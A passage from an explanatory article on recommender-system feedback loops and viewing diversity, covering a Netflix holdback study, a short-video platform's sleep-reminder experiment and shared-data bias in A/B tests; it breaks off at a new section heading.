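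The model also holds the amount of data about each title fixed, which leaves out the feedback loop. In practice, showing the documentary to more people produces more data about it, which raises its α and lets the next version of the recommender recommend it with more confidence. So a loop that reinforces hits when the system defaults to them could spread viewing across more titles once that default weakens.

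### Older algorithms, in a model only

An experiment can compare only the versions a company is willing to run on real users, but with their statistical model of Netflix viewing, Zielnicki and colleagues could estimate what much cruder recommenders would do. Five of the six authors also worked on the holdback paper. At the time of the study, five of the six were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

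The researchers fitted the model to the viewing of about two million US users over 35 days in February and March 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available. Each day, a user in the model picks one title or none. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, and it increases if the homepage recommended the title. Netflix recommends titles people were already likely to watch, so the researchers used the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations to explore, which let them separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's taste. They then replaced the recommendations in the model with other lists and recalculated what people would watch.

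| Modelled recommender | Engagement | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

All figures are changes from the recommender in use in 2025. Matrix factorisation was the approach Netflix used about ten years earlier. Measured by HHI, it would concentrate viewing almost as much as a list of hits would, while the current system spreads viewing nearly as widely as random recommendations would. The comparison may overstate the current system's advantage, though, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation that Netflix never ran.

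No real viewer received any of these three alternatives. The study's randomised experiment instead measured where viewing went when Netflix showed some titles less often. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the others. If a comedy loses 100 plays and a thriller gains 20 of them, for example, 20 per cent of the lost viewing moved to the thriller. The model's predictions of these shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones.

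That is good evidence that the model captures how viewers substitute one title for another when recommendations change a little. But the experiment's changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, and replacing the whole recommender with a list of hits is a far larger change. The experiment also did not test the predicted changes in HHI. The modelled recommenders never retrain on the choices they cause, so the figures estimate a static effect.

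The holdback offers a rough check on the model's ten-year estimate. If HHI had fallen steadily over ten years from 37.5 per cent above today's level, it would have dropped by about 0.5 per cent every two months, but the holdback measured a two-month drop of 1.2 per cent. Aridor and colleagues also calculate that the two months of changes produced about 5 per cent of the modelled ten-year gain in engagement, while a steady pace would give less than 2 per cent. Progress may have sped up, the model may understate the gap, or some of the gains seen over two months may fade.

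### More titles, perhaps of one kind

The fall in concentration across the catalogue could have gone together with narrower viewing per person, as in the podcast test.

Suppose a viewer in the control arm plays five hits: a crime drama, a baking contest, a comedy, a cartoon and a football documentary. Her genre entropy is 1.61. In the treatment arm, she would have played six lesser-known crime dramas, for an entropy of 0. Her viewing would add to the number of distinct titles and reduce the superstars' share, even though she would watch only one genre.

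The 1.2 per cent rise in distinct titles is the only result that bears on individual diversity. It was larger than the rise in plays, so it does not come just from people watching more. But Netflix counted titles per account, which a whole household may share. Aridor and colleagues report no measure of genre or of how similar a person's titles are to one another.

### Whose data trained the control group's recommender?

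Both arms began with a recommender trained on years of choices made under earlier Netflix recommenders. The experiment therefore measures how improving the recommender affects an existing feedback loop, and it has no group in which the loop was stopped.

How much of the feedback loop the comparison captures depends on how Netflix trained the control arm's models during the 60 days. Aridor and colleagues call the control algorithm "frozen", but they don't specify in the main text or appendices whether its models kept learning, or from whose viewing. A model that stopped learning in February would have had trouble ranking titles added later. It seems more likely that Netflix froze the system's design and kept retraining it, but this is a guess.

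If the control models did stop learning, they grew more out of date each week, as the German news site's algorithm did when an error cut off its new data. Part of Netflix's result would then come from fresher data and from the feedback loop running in only one arm, so the effect of better algorithms would be smaller than it appears.

Netflix could instead have trained the control models on all members' viewing. Facebook did this when it tested a new recommender for Reels, its short videos. Both arms' models retrained every hour on a common pool of data from many recommenders, according to *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024). At Netflix, nearly all the data in such a pool would come from members using the improving version. If that version led people to watch more middle-tail titles, the old algorithm would learn from those plays too and recommend such titles more often. The loop would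 then affect both arms, and the difference between them would leave out most of its effect. This is shared-data bias, which arises because a model trained on both arms' data differs from one trained on either arm's data alone, as *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) sets out formally.

Under a third arrangement, the control models would have trained only on the control arm's viewing, so the comparison would have included 60 days of the feedback loop's effect. But the control arm was a small fraction of Netflix's members, so its models would have had far less data than the main service's. In the paper's model, less data means more reliance on hits. The control arm would therefore have become more concentrated partly because it had less data, a problem that would disappear if every member used the old version. This would have made the improvements look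 better than they are. Sigerson and colleagues note that keeping an algorithm's data separate can itself make a test differ from what happens after launch.

Even with that question settled, 60 days is a short time for tastes and training data to affect each other. The weekly estimates of viewing hours, plays and active days were steady or rising, but Aridor and colleagues do not give weekly figures for concentration. Even if the gap between the two recommenders widened, the feedback loop might not be the cause, because Netflix kept adding improvements and each one could widen the gap by itself.

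Sigerson and colleagues report that in 95 per cent of 200 earlier Netflix tests, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. This is reassuring about launch decisions, but it does not cover effects beyond two months or effects on diversity. Effects can keep growing for much longer. When the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

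## A short-video platform's sleep reminder changes what its algorithm shows

One of China's largest short-video platforms ran a simpler experiment than Netflix, which kept adding changes throughout its own. The platform changed one thing for about a week, then returned everyone to the same rules and kept recording. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) used the records to trace the feedback loop: how a changed recommendation affected what people watched, and how that affected what the algorithm recommended over the next eight weeks.

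### One extra video

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user sees about 400 full-screen videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. For a campaign against late-night scrolling, 28 celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was time to sleep.

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted its sleep-reminder clips to a random 10 per cent of registered users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its algorithm added a fixed bonus to the clips' scores for these users. The bonus ended once a user had received one clip. The other 90 per cent got the ordinary ranking, which occasionally included a reminder.

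Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who used the app on the first day, half from each arm. In the treatment arm, 18.48 per cent received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26 per cent in the control arm. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Their exposure to the reminders and time on the app were practically the same in both arms, which suggests that the bonus worked only at night, as planned.

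The change was tiny, at most one in about 3,200 of the videos recommended to a treated user over the eight-day campaign. Luo and colleagues put it at 0.25 per cent, or one in 400, but that figure covers a single day.

### People stay up later

The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, users in the treatment arm spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night than those in the control arm, and 2.18 per cent more time overall.

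These averages include the four fifths of treated users who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues also estimate the effect on people who saw a reminder only because of the bonus, by dividing the difference in viewing by the difference in exposure. This gives a 93 per cent rise in night use, but the percentage is inflated because it compares these users' extra viewing with an average that includes people who never use the app at night. Measured against the average night user, the rise would be about 60 per cent. The calculation assumes that the bonus affected people only through the clip.

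The effect outlasted the campaign. The treatment arm's extra night use was 13.82 per cent in the campaign week and 6.93 per cent in the week after, then declined slowly to 3.60 per cent in week 8. Its extra total time on the app stayed between 0.8 and 1.0 per cent for six weeks, after which the remaining difference could be due to chance.

### Watching what happens after the treatment ends

The eight later weeks are what Google's advertising researchers call a post-period. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains the idea. While a test is running, the arms differ both because of what they are getting now and because of what they got earlier. Once both arms get the same thing, any remaining difference must come from the earlier treatment or from chance.

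Google used this method and found that seeing more or worse ads made people less willing to click on them later, and the company cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

The drawback is that researchers get the result only after the treatment has ended, though waiting is easier for a week-long campaign. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second experiment that runs alongside the first. Each day, a fresh random group gets the new version for that day only, and the researchers compare it with the group that has had the new version all along. Both groups see the same version that day, so the difference between them comes from what they saw on earlier days.

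A post-period is harder to interpret on a service with personal recommendations. After 6 May the platform applied the same ranking rules to both arms, but the feeds could still differ because users had different viewing histories. A lasting gap can come from changes in the users, in what the algorithm recommends, or both. The podcast test at Spotify also had a post-period, but it used two fixed lists, so there was no learning to trace. The short-video platform recorded what its algorithm recommended as well as what people played, so Luo and colleagues could check whether the feed had changed.

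### A small, lasting change in the feed

They sorted videos into 38 categories and compared each category's share of the feed between the two arms. The table gives results for eight of the categories, averaged over weeks 1 to 8.

| Category | Share of control feed | Relative change in share | Relative change in number of videos shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.89% | +6.83% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.45% | +4.22% |
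| Sports | 1.83% | +1.34% | +3.61% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +0.58% | +2.14% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | −0.94% | +0.52% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.29% | +0.94% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.79% | −2.45% |
| Books and reading | 1.26% | −2.41% | −0.80% |

These are relative changes in small shares. Games' share of the feed rose by 3.89 per cent, from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent. The gains in all the categories that grew add up to about 0.4 percentage points, and the losses in the others total the same. In a feed of 400 videos a day, that means between one and two videos changed category.

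The change may have been concentrated in a few users. If it all came from the 16 per cent of treated users who saw a reminder because of the bonus, about 2.5 per cent of each of their feeds, or ten videos a day, changed category.

Entertainment took up a larger share of treated users' feeds, and civic news and current affairs took up a smaller share. Treated users still received slightly more videos in both news categories than the control arm did, because they spent more time on the app. Videos about books and cars fell in both share and number.

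The change shows no sign of growing over time. Games gained 3.85 per cent in the campaign week, almost exactly their average gain over the next eight weeks. That average could hide a rise followed by a fall, but a feedback loop that kept amplifying the initial change should have produced a noticeably higher average.

After the campaign, the extra night use fell by half and kept falling, while the gain for games stayed the same. This also helps to rule out the explanation that users' daily mix changed only because they watched more at night, when people may watch different things than they do during the day.

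These figures don't measure how diverse any one user's feed is. The extra 0.15 percentage points for games could mean that every treated user saw about 0.6 more gaming videos a day, or that one in a hundred saw 60 more. Extra gaming videos narrow the feed of someone who already saw little else, but they add a category for someone who had never seen one.

The average feed was about equally varied in both arms. Its Shannon entropy, calculated from the 38 category shares, was about 3.3 in the control arm and differed by less than 0.001 in the treatment arm. The mix changed, but several small categories gained share and several other small ones lost it, so the overall spread stayed almost the same.

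### What the algorithm never shows, it never learns

Luo and colleagues explain the lasting change by "forced exploration". An algorithm that predicts a user has little interest in a category rarely shows it to her, so it gets little data that could correct the prediction. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the same problem for items and groups of users that a system neglects. An outside push breaks the cycle by showing her something the algorithm would have left out, and her response becomes new training data.

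They set this out in a small model. Let m be the share of the feed that the algorithm gives to a category, based on its estimate of the user's taste, and let θ be her true taste, both on a scale from 0 to 1. After new data arrive, the average estimate becomes

m(new) = (1 − ω) · m + ω · θ

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the new data are more informative. The model also assumes that changing the feed has a cost, so the platform changes it only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold.

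Suppose the algorithm gives celebrity videos 10 per cent of a user's feed, her true taste would justify 30 per cent, and the threshold for changing the feed is 5 percentage points. Her ordinary viewing contains few celebrity videos, so ω is 0.1. The estimate rises to 12 per cent, too small a change to alter the feed. A campaign that shows her more celebrity videos raises ω to 0.5. The estimate is then 20 per cent, and the platform doubles the category's share. The new share remains after the campaign because it matches the algorithm's estimate.

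The threshold is a convenient assumption, and Luo and colleagues do not claim to have observed one. The trap can arise without a threshold, as it did for the guitar series in the toy app at the start.

The toy app also shows why a single push might not be enough. After a month, the scores for baking and football are close to 0.50. If the company forced the app to show a guitar episode and the user clicked, guitar's score would rise to 2/6, or 0.33, and the app would still not choose it. Guitar would need three forced showings and three clicks to reach 0.50. One reminder clip could have a larger effect on a real platform only if the algorithm also uses it to update its predictions about other videos. Modern recommenders do this, which would explain how a clip about bedtime could lead to more gaming videos.

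The pattern across categories partly fits this explanation. Categories that had appeared often in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content gained the most share, and the relationship was strong (p < 0.001). But celebrity entertainment gained less than games, anime or sports, and its gain fell from 1.46 per cent in the campaign week to 0.58 per cent afterwards. If the algorithm had been underestimating people's interest in celebrities, that category should have had one of the largest gains.

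Luo and colleagues also tested whether the feed changed most for users whose tastes the algorithm had not yet worked out. They divided users into five equal groups by how much celebrity content the algorithm had recommended to them before the campaign. The middle groups should have provided the most new information, because the algorithm had already identified the fans and had probably classified the uninterested correctly. Celebrity content's share of the feed rose by 1.13 per cent in the second group and 1.71 per cent in the third, compared with 0.62 per cent in the fourth and fifth and no gain in the first. These differences are only about 0.03 percentage points in absolute terms, and none is statistically significant, so the pattern could easily be chance.

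### Learning or advertising?

The clips may have worked as advertisements. A friendly message from a famous actor could make someone want more celebrity videos, and perhaps more of other entertainment. In that case, the campaign would have changed people's tastes instead of revealing tastes the algorithm had missed.

To tell the two apart, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

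The conversion rate is the proportion of recommended videos that people play. In the control arm, it was about 27 per cent for celebrity entertainment and 20 per cent for games. The algorithm controls how many videos are recommended, while the conversion rate depends on how users respond to them. If the clips had worked as advertisements, the conversion rate should have risen most for celebrity videos and related categories.

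Conversion rose in almost every category, and the gains had no clear link with how closely a category was related to celebrity content (p = 0.23). For example, science and law gained more than celebrity entertainment in weeks 1 to 8. Luo and colleagues conclude that the algorithm got better at choosing videos within each category, which is consistent with it having learned from the new data.

This evidence favours their explanation, but it doesn't cleanly separate the algorithm's effect from that of advertising. If the clips made people keener on games, the algorithm would respond to the extra plays by recommending more gaming videos, including some that suited each user less well. Recommendations would then rise, and the conversion rate might not, even though advertising had started the process. With only 38 categories, the test could also miss a moderate link.

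Live-stream viewing is better evidence against a general change in users. The video feed's algorithm does not control live streams, and treated users watched no more of them than the control group did in any of the nine weeks. If the clips had made people like the app more, or got them used to opening it at night, live viewing would probably have risen too.

Changes in behaviour can last without an algorithm that learns. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that paid American adults to use social media less for three weeks. Their use fell by 39 per cent during the payments, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still about 8 per cent, or 12 minutes a day, below the control group's. Allcott and colleagues attribute this lasting reduction to habit. Extra night use on the video platform followed a similar pattern, dropping sharply and then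 tapering off slowly, so usage figures alone could not show that the algorithm had learned anything.

A treatment can also change a user's account. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which people assigned to X's algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists and kept following them after switching the algorithm off. Those follows would remain even if neither the algorithm nor the users' habits had changed.

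The change in the feed is therefore the central evidence that the feedback loop operated. It holds under the advertising explanation too, since the algorithm would still have responded to users' new behaviour with different recommendations. The two explanations differ in whether the campaign revealed a taste or created one. If users already had the taste, the earlier feed had been leaving out videos they would have enjoyed, whereas if the campaign created it, the algorithm only adapted to the change.

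### Could the campaign have changed the control group's feed?

Because the platform trains its models on everybody's viewing, shared-data bias could have affected this test too. A popular reminder clip might, for instance, have earned a higher score for all users. Luo and colleagues did not test for this directly, but they give four reasons to expect little of it:

- Only 10 per cent of users were in the treatment arm, so they supplied a small part of the training data.
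- The bonus changed very few of the videos those users saw.
- The platform updates its models in batches, which delays any effect on other people.
- Each user's recommendations depend mainly on her own history.

The first reason is weaker for the reminder clips themselves. With 400 million users, 10 per cent of them in treatment, and the sample's exposure rates, roughly seven million treated users and eight million control users would have been shown one. Nearly half of the clips' audience would then have come from the treatment arm. Some of the control arm's 2.26 per cent exposure could be a result of the campaign.

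Luo and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds. This is reasonable for the differences in the feed if the treated users' data pushed both arms' feeds in the same direction, because the measured differences between the arms would then be smaller than the true effects.

The small treatment arm also makes it hard to predict what would happen if every user got the bonus. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes how a new policy given to a few users operates in an environment that the old policy still dominates. Creators had no reason to respond to a week-long bonus for a tenth of the audience. If a platform boosted a category for everybody, as some have done in planned exploration, creators might make more of it, and the feed could change more than it did here.

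## Google's country test and the problem of shared training data

The sleep-reminder campaign may have changed the control group's feed as well, because the short-video platform trains its models on all users' viewing. Most A/B tests of recommenders may have the same problem. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) write in *BAFF* that the standard practice is to train both arms' models on one pooled log. Each arm's recommender then learns from the other arm's users too.

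### What a subtraction hides

An A/B test measures the difference between two arms, so it cannot detect a change that affects both equally. Suppose the average user's viewing has an entropy of 1.50 when a test starts, and each arm's recommender learns only from its own users. After three months, entropy is 1.30 in the control arm and 1.32 in the treatment arm. The test correctly measures a gain of 0.02 from the new recommender. But entropy fell by about 0.2 in both arms, and the comparison cannot show whether the recommenders or the season caused the drop.

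Something similar could have happened in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, where individual Gini rose at about the same rate whatever the adoption rate. A test comparing two adoption rates would have missed this rise because it occurred in both arms. Detecting it requires an arm whose recommender does not learn from its own output, as in the four-arm design described later.

Pooled training data create a different problem, because they can hide a difference between two feedback loops. For example, entropy might fall to 1.30 if everyone used the old recommender but stay at 1.50 if everyone used the new one. In a test with pooled data, both recommenders learn from the same mixture of old and new viewing, so both arms might end at 1.40. The measured difference would be zero, although the test was designed to measure the 0.20 difference between using one recommender for everyone and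 using the other.

### The no-interference assumption

The difference between the two arms' averages gives the effect of a launch only if no user's outcome depends on which arm other users are in. This no-interference assumption is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which also requires that each treatment come in a single version.

Training on pooled data from treatment and control users violates both parts of the stable unit treatment value assumption. A treated user's clicks change the model that serves control users, so her assignment affects their outcomes. The treatment also includes the data the algorithm was trained on. If half of that data comes from the old algorithm and half from the new one, treated users receive a version of the new algorithm that no user would get after a full launch.

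The resulting error is shared-data bias, which the literature calls symbiosis bias. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Google, aimed to measure it and compare remedies. They thought a test should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm and suppress any loop between the two. Ideally, each algorithm would learn from exactly the data it would have if everybody used it, but this is impossible while half the users are using the other algorithm.

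### One user's data in another user's feed

Brennan and colleagues model the outcome for user i as

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ) · M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if user i gets the new algorithm and 0 if she gets the old one. The term β is how well an algorithm does on its own, M is the number of items in the catalogue, and δ is what each extra item adds. The last term covers what the system learns from other users. The weight wᵢⱼ is large if user j's behaviour helps the system a lot in choosing what to show user i, as it would for two people with similar tastes. The value γ(a, b) is how much a user of algorithm a gains from the data of a user of algorithm b.

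Let w be the total weight on other people's data for an average user. The true effect of moving everybody from the old algorithm to the new one is then

β(1) − β(0) + M · [δ(1) − δ(0)] + w · [γ(1,1) − γ(0,0)]

An ordinary test with equal arms measures the first two parts correctly. It measures the wrong quantity for the third, because each user's recommendations come from a model trained half on data from treated users and half on data from control users.

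The outcomes in the paper are engagement and the rate at which people take up recommended items. Applying the model to diversity is an inference, but an easy one for individual diversity, because a user's entropy is another per-user outcome. The formulas do not apply directly to the HHI or Gini coefficient of a whole market, because these are not averages over users. The mechanism is the same, though, since two arms that train on the same plays tend to recommend the same hits.

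### Four designs, one example

To compare the designs, suppose each user's data are worth 1 if she has the old algorithm and 3 if she has the new one, regardless of which algorithm trains on them. The new algorithm might explore more and so produce more informative clicks. Nothing else differs, and w is 1. If everybody moved to the new algorithm, the outcome would rise from 1 to 3, so the true effect is 2.

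In an ordinary test with equal arms, both models train on a log that is half old data and half new. Each arm gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so the measured effect is 0.

A clustered test assigns whole groups of similar users, such as the residents of a country, to one arm. The system then learns about each user mostly from people in the same arm. If 80 per cent of the learning comes from a user's own cluster and the rest comes equally from both arms, treated users get 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 and control users get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the measured effect is 1.6.

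A data-diverted test randomises individual users and trains each arm's model only on that arm's data, so neither model learns from the other arm's users. But each model has only half the data it would have after a launch. Treated users therefore get ½ × 3 = 1.5 and control users ½ × 1 = 0.5, for a measured effect of 1.

A co-diverted test splits the items as well as the users, so treated users see only treated items. In this example it also gives 1, because neither algorithm benefits more than the other from a larger catalogue. If one did, halving the catalogue would add an error.

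| Design | Bias with equal arms | Measured effect (true effect 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ½w · [γ(0,0) + γ(1,0) − γ(1,1) − γ(0,1)] | 0 |
| Clustered | The same, times the share of learning that crosses clusters | 1.6 |
| Data-diverted | ½w · [γ(0,0) − γ(1,1)] | 1 |
| Co-diverted | ½w · [γ(0,0) − γ(1,1)] + ½M · [δ(0) − δ(1)] | 1 |

Shared data can exaggerate an effect as well as shrink it. Suppose the new algorithm learns more from the old one's data than from its own, so that γ(1,0) is 4 and γ(1,1) is 3, while γ is 1 for the old algorithm whichever data it learns from. The true effect is still 2, but the ordinary test gives 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. An estimate from a pooled test is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the true effect.

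These bias formulas leave out what the system learns from a user's own history, because that data always comes from her own arm of the experiment. If her own history supplied 30 per cent of the learning in the main example, the ordinary test would give 0.6 instead of 0.

An ordinary test should therefore be more likely to miss a feedback loop's effect on collective diversity than its effect on individual diversity, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. The toy app at the start narrowed one viewer's recommendations to baking and football by counting her own clicks, and an ordinary test could detect a difference in that kind of narrowing. Concentration on hits depends mostly on everyone's plays added together, and pooled data hide that part of the loop.

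### What separation costs

Companies usually give a new algorithm to a small share of users first, but data diversion can give misleading results when the arms are unequal. If 10 per cent of users are in treatment, their model gets 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in the example, while the control model gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The measured effect is −0.6, so the better algorithm appears to be worse. The usual remedy is to form two equal arms and leave everybody else on the old algorithm, outside the analysis. With 10 per cent in each arm, the measured effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which has the right sign but is a tenth of the true size.

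These figures assume that the value of data rises linearly, but real models usually gain less from each extra record than from the one before. Even so, if recommenders with less data rely more on hits, as in the Netflix model, a data-diverted test might make both arms look more concentrated than they would be after a full launch.

Splitting the catalogue makes measures of concentration hard to compare between arms. If one video takes 10 per cent of all plays and thousands of small ones share the rest, a random split puts the popular video in only one arm. It would take about 18 per cent of that arm's plays and contribute 0.033 to its HHI, while the other arm's HHI would be close to zero. This gap would appear even if both arms used the same algorithm.

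In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured another drawback of splitting the catalogue. They ran the same algorithm in every arm on a short-video platform and changed only how many creators' new posts each arm could show. One group of viewers could see new posts from 70 per cent of the creators, and another group of the same size from 10 per cent. The second group spent 12.3 per cent less time on the new posts and finished 19.0 per cent fewer of them. A smaller arm, with 2 per cent of viewers and 2 per cent of creators, lost 29.8 per cent of viewing time.

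Their explanation is that a recommender picks the best match from many candidates, and fewer candidates make for a worse best match. If a few videos suit a viewer exceptionally well, the proportion lost when a test keeps a fraction p of the catalogue is about

L = 1 − p^(1/α)

where α describes how rare those exceptional matches are. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so under that assumption a bigger catalogue would not make the problem go away. Shen and colleagues estimate α at 14.9 for viewing time. Keeping half the catalogue would then cost about 4.5 per cent, and keeping the loss to 5 per cent would take 47 per cent of creators and viewers in each arm. That leaves room for only one such test at a time. The formula also underestimated the damage in the smallest cell, where it predicted a loss of 21.3 per cent.

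In a real comparison, the loss affects both arms and mostly cancels out, but the test then measures the new algorithm in a service with poorer matches than the one it would launch into. Viewers with the smaller catalogue also spent 0.4 per cent more time on established content, so the test would measure diversity in a service where people see less new material than usual. Platforms have also used co-diversion to learn the value of a larger pool of discoverable items. This use belongs with the deliberate exploration tests described later.

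### A hundred simulated users

The formulas describe a settled state, so Brennan and colleagues also simulated the weeks when a loop is still developing. They gave 100 users 1,000 items, released ten at a time over 100 periods, so that there were always new items the system had little data on. Ten numbers described each user's tastes and ten described each item. In each period, a user took the item she expected to like best, favoring items near the top of her list, or took nothing if none seemed good enough. She could take each item only once.

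Recommendations were random for the first ten periods. After that, the researchers divided the users between two of four algorithms:

- an oracle that knows what each user will like best
- random recommendation
- item-based collaborative filtering, the kind the retailer tested
- user-based collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users have taken

They tested the pairs under each of the four designs. To find the true result for an algorithm, they gave it to everybody.

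In most pairings, the ordinary test misjudged at least one algorithm. In the worst cases, it estimated a take-up rate nearly ten times the true one. An algorithm that explores little can do well in such a test because it learns from its competitor's exploration, while the competitor's users receive the poor suggestions that exploring produces. Consistent with this, the bias usually shrank as the tested algorithm got a larger share of users, since there was less of the competitor's data to learn from.

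All three alternative designs reduced the bias. When taste groups were clearly distinct, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, but the ranking depended on the pair of algorithms and on how distinct the groups were. When user-based filtering competed with item-based filtering, the ordinary and clustered tests were the most biased if tastes overlapped heavily, whereas the co-diverted test was the most biased if they were well separated. Clustering's one advantage throughout was that it did not leave the models with too little data or too few items, which would have created a new error in the opposite direction.

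The simulation recorded how often people accepted recommendations but not which items they converged on. Its users closely resemble those in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues that inspired it, in which repeated retraining made users' choices more alike. Together, the two simulations suggest that an ordinary test of a retraining recommender against random recommendation would understate how much more alike the recommender makes users' choices, because half of its training log would come from random recommendations. None of these papers includes that test.

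### A quarter of the countries

The evidence from real users comes from a Google test on a recommender with millions of users, in a service the paper does not name. Google randomised countries instead of people and gave 25 per cent of the countries a new algorithm that boosted recently published content. Countries make natural clusters because people tend to watch what others in their country watch, but the clusters are imperfect because some content is popular across borders.

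Brennan and colleagues expected the boost to affect control countries too. Treated users would see more new videos, and the shared model would learn from their reactions which ones were good. It would then recommend those videos to people with similar tastes in control countries, even though the algorithm there had no boost.

To check this, they estimated each country's exposure to the treated countries from the overlap in the content their users had previously engaged with. They then compared this overlap with the change in each country's engagement with recent content from the weeks before the test to the test period. In control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where the overlap was greater, while in treated countries the overlap made almost no difference.

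That pattern fits the model. The effect grew in proportion to exposure, and control countries gained from the treated countries' exploration. Treated countries, which already had the boost, gained little from one another's exploration.

The test is not conclusive, and Brennan and colleagues do not call it rigorous evidence. It is a before-and-after comparison of countries whose overlap with others was not random. Countries with a lot of international viewing would have high exposure under almost any assignment, and they might have been turning to newer content anyway. The flat line among treated countries counts against this explanation, since a general trend should have appeared there too, unless the boost was large enough to hide it.

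A cleaner analysis would compare control countries that have the same total overlap with the rest of the world but, by chance, different amounts of overlap with treated countries. Viewers could also have sent new videos to friends abroad without a model recommending them. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, attribute the result to shared data but accept that contact between viewers may have contributed, although Google randomised whole countries to limit it.

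The results include no measure of diversity, and recent videos could be more or less varied than older ones. But if the leak was real, any change in variety caused by the boost would have partly reached the control countries, so comparing diversity between the two groups of countries would have understated that change. The leak should be larger in an ordinary test, where treated and control users live in the same places and watch the same things.

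Randomising countries instead of users also makes estimates less precise. Brennan and colleagues expect the error to grow by a factor of about the square root of the number of users per cluster, which is about 700 for 100 million users in 200 countries. This rule assumes clusters of equal size. Countries differ in size, and Brennan and colleagues expect unequal clusters to increase the error further.

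Testing by country, however, has an advantage for measuring collective diversity that the paper does not mention. An ordinary test yields one HHI per arm, whereas 50 treated countries yield 50 HHIs, one per national market. Researchers can compare these with the HHIs of the control countries in the usual way.

### Keeping all the data but weighting it

Separate logs waste data, because much of what the control arm's users watch would also help train the new model. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Nian Si of the University of Chicago proposes training both models on the whole log and weighting each record by how likely it was to arise in that model's arm.

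An extra model estimates e, the probability that a record with given features came from a treated user. If a share p of users is in treatment, the record gets a weight of e/p in the treatment model and (1 − e)/(1 − p) in the control model. For example, if half of users are in treatment and the new algorithm recommends a kind of video three times as often as the old one, e is 0.75 for records of that kind, so they get a weight of 1.5 in the treatment model and 0.5 in the control model. If both algorithms recommend something equally often, e is 0.5 and both weights are 1.

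Si proves that if the probabilities are accurate, the weighted log has the same mix as the log of the arm's own users. Of all the weights that achieve this, these weights have the smallest average square, which keeps the estimates as steady as possible.

His simulation comes closer to measuring diversity than anything else in this literature, because one of its outcomes is the mix of content. Each of 1.28 million users sees one video, chosen from 50 short and 50 long ones. The algorithms predict whether the user will finish a video and how long they will watch, then combine the two predictions in a weighted sum. The treatment cuts the weight on finishing from 10 to 9, which favours long videos.

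Si compared weighted training with three other methods: pooled data, separate data for each arm, and models frozen at the start. He ran each test 100 times, then another 100 times with the same algorithm in both arms. In the second set of runs, a correct method should find a difference about 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for the share of short videos, in percentage points.

| Training method | Average error | Spread between repeated tests | False alarms with identical arms |
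|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Frozen models | +1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

The test with pooled data understated the fall in short videos that a full launch would cause. The frozen models never learned from the treatment's output, so the test that used them measured something close to the static effect, and the 1.1 points it missed are roughly the loop effect. The pooled test missed more than that, even though its models retrained throughout. Retraining models during a test therefore doesn't guarantee that the test measures the loop.

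The false alarms are a serious weakness of the methods that separate or reweight the data. The standard calculation of error treats users as independent, but every user in an arm gets recommendations from the same model. If that model happens to drift towards short videos during training, the whole arm's recommendations do too. With separate data, the true spread between tests was about 15 times the standard estimate.

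The usual way to put a margin of error on an HHI or a Gini is to bootstrap the arm's users. This should fail for the same reason, because it resamples the users but keeps the same model. A platform could split each arm into several groups, train a separate model on each, and measure how much the groups differ, although each model would then have even less data.

The main test of weighted training was that simulation, in which the two algorithms differed by a single number. The method also requires a company to train two full models as well as the model that estimates probabilities. Oh and colleagues, at the advertising company Dable, tried a cruder version, in which the new model trains on a record from the control arm only if the new model would have chosen a similar advert and made a similar bid.

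The methods ran live for three days alongside a reference model trained only on its own traffic. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 units of local currency, compared with 9.73 for the model trained on pooled data, 10.74 for the one trained on separate data, and 20.02 for one that filtered records by bid. The filtered model came closest to the reference, but the test covered a single advertiser, and the 95 per cent intervals of all four models overlap. The results suggest that separate data can mislead about as much as pooled data when traffic is low.

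### When the better algorithm still wins

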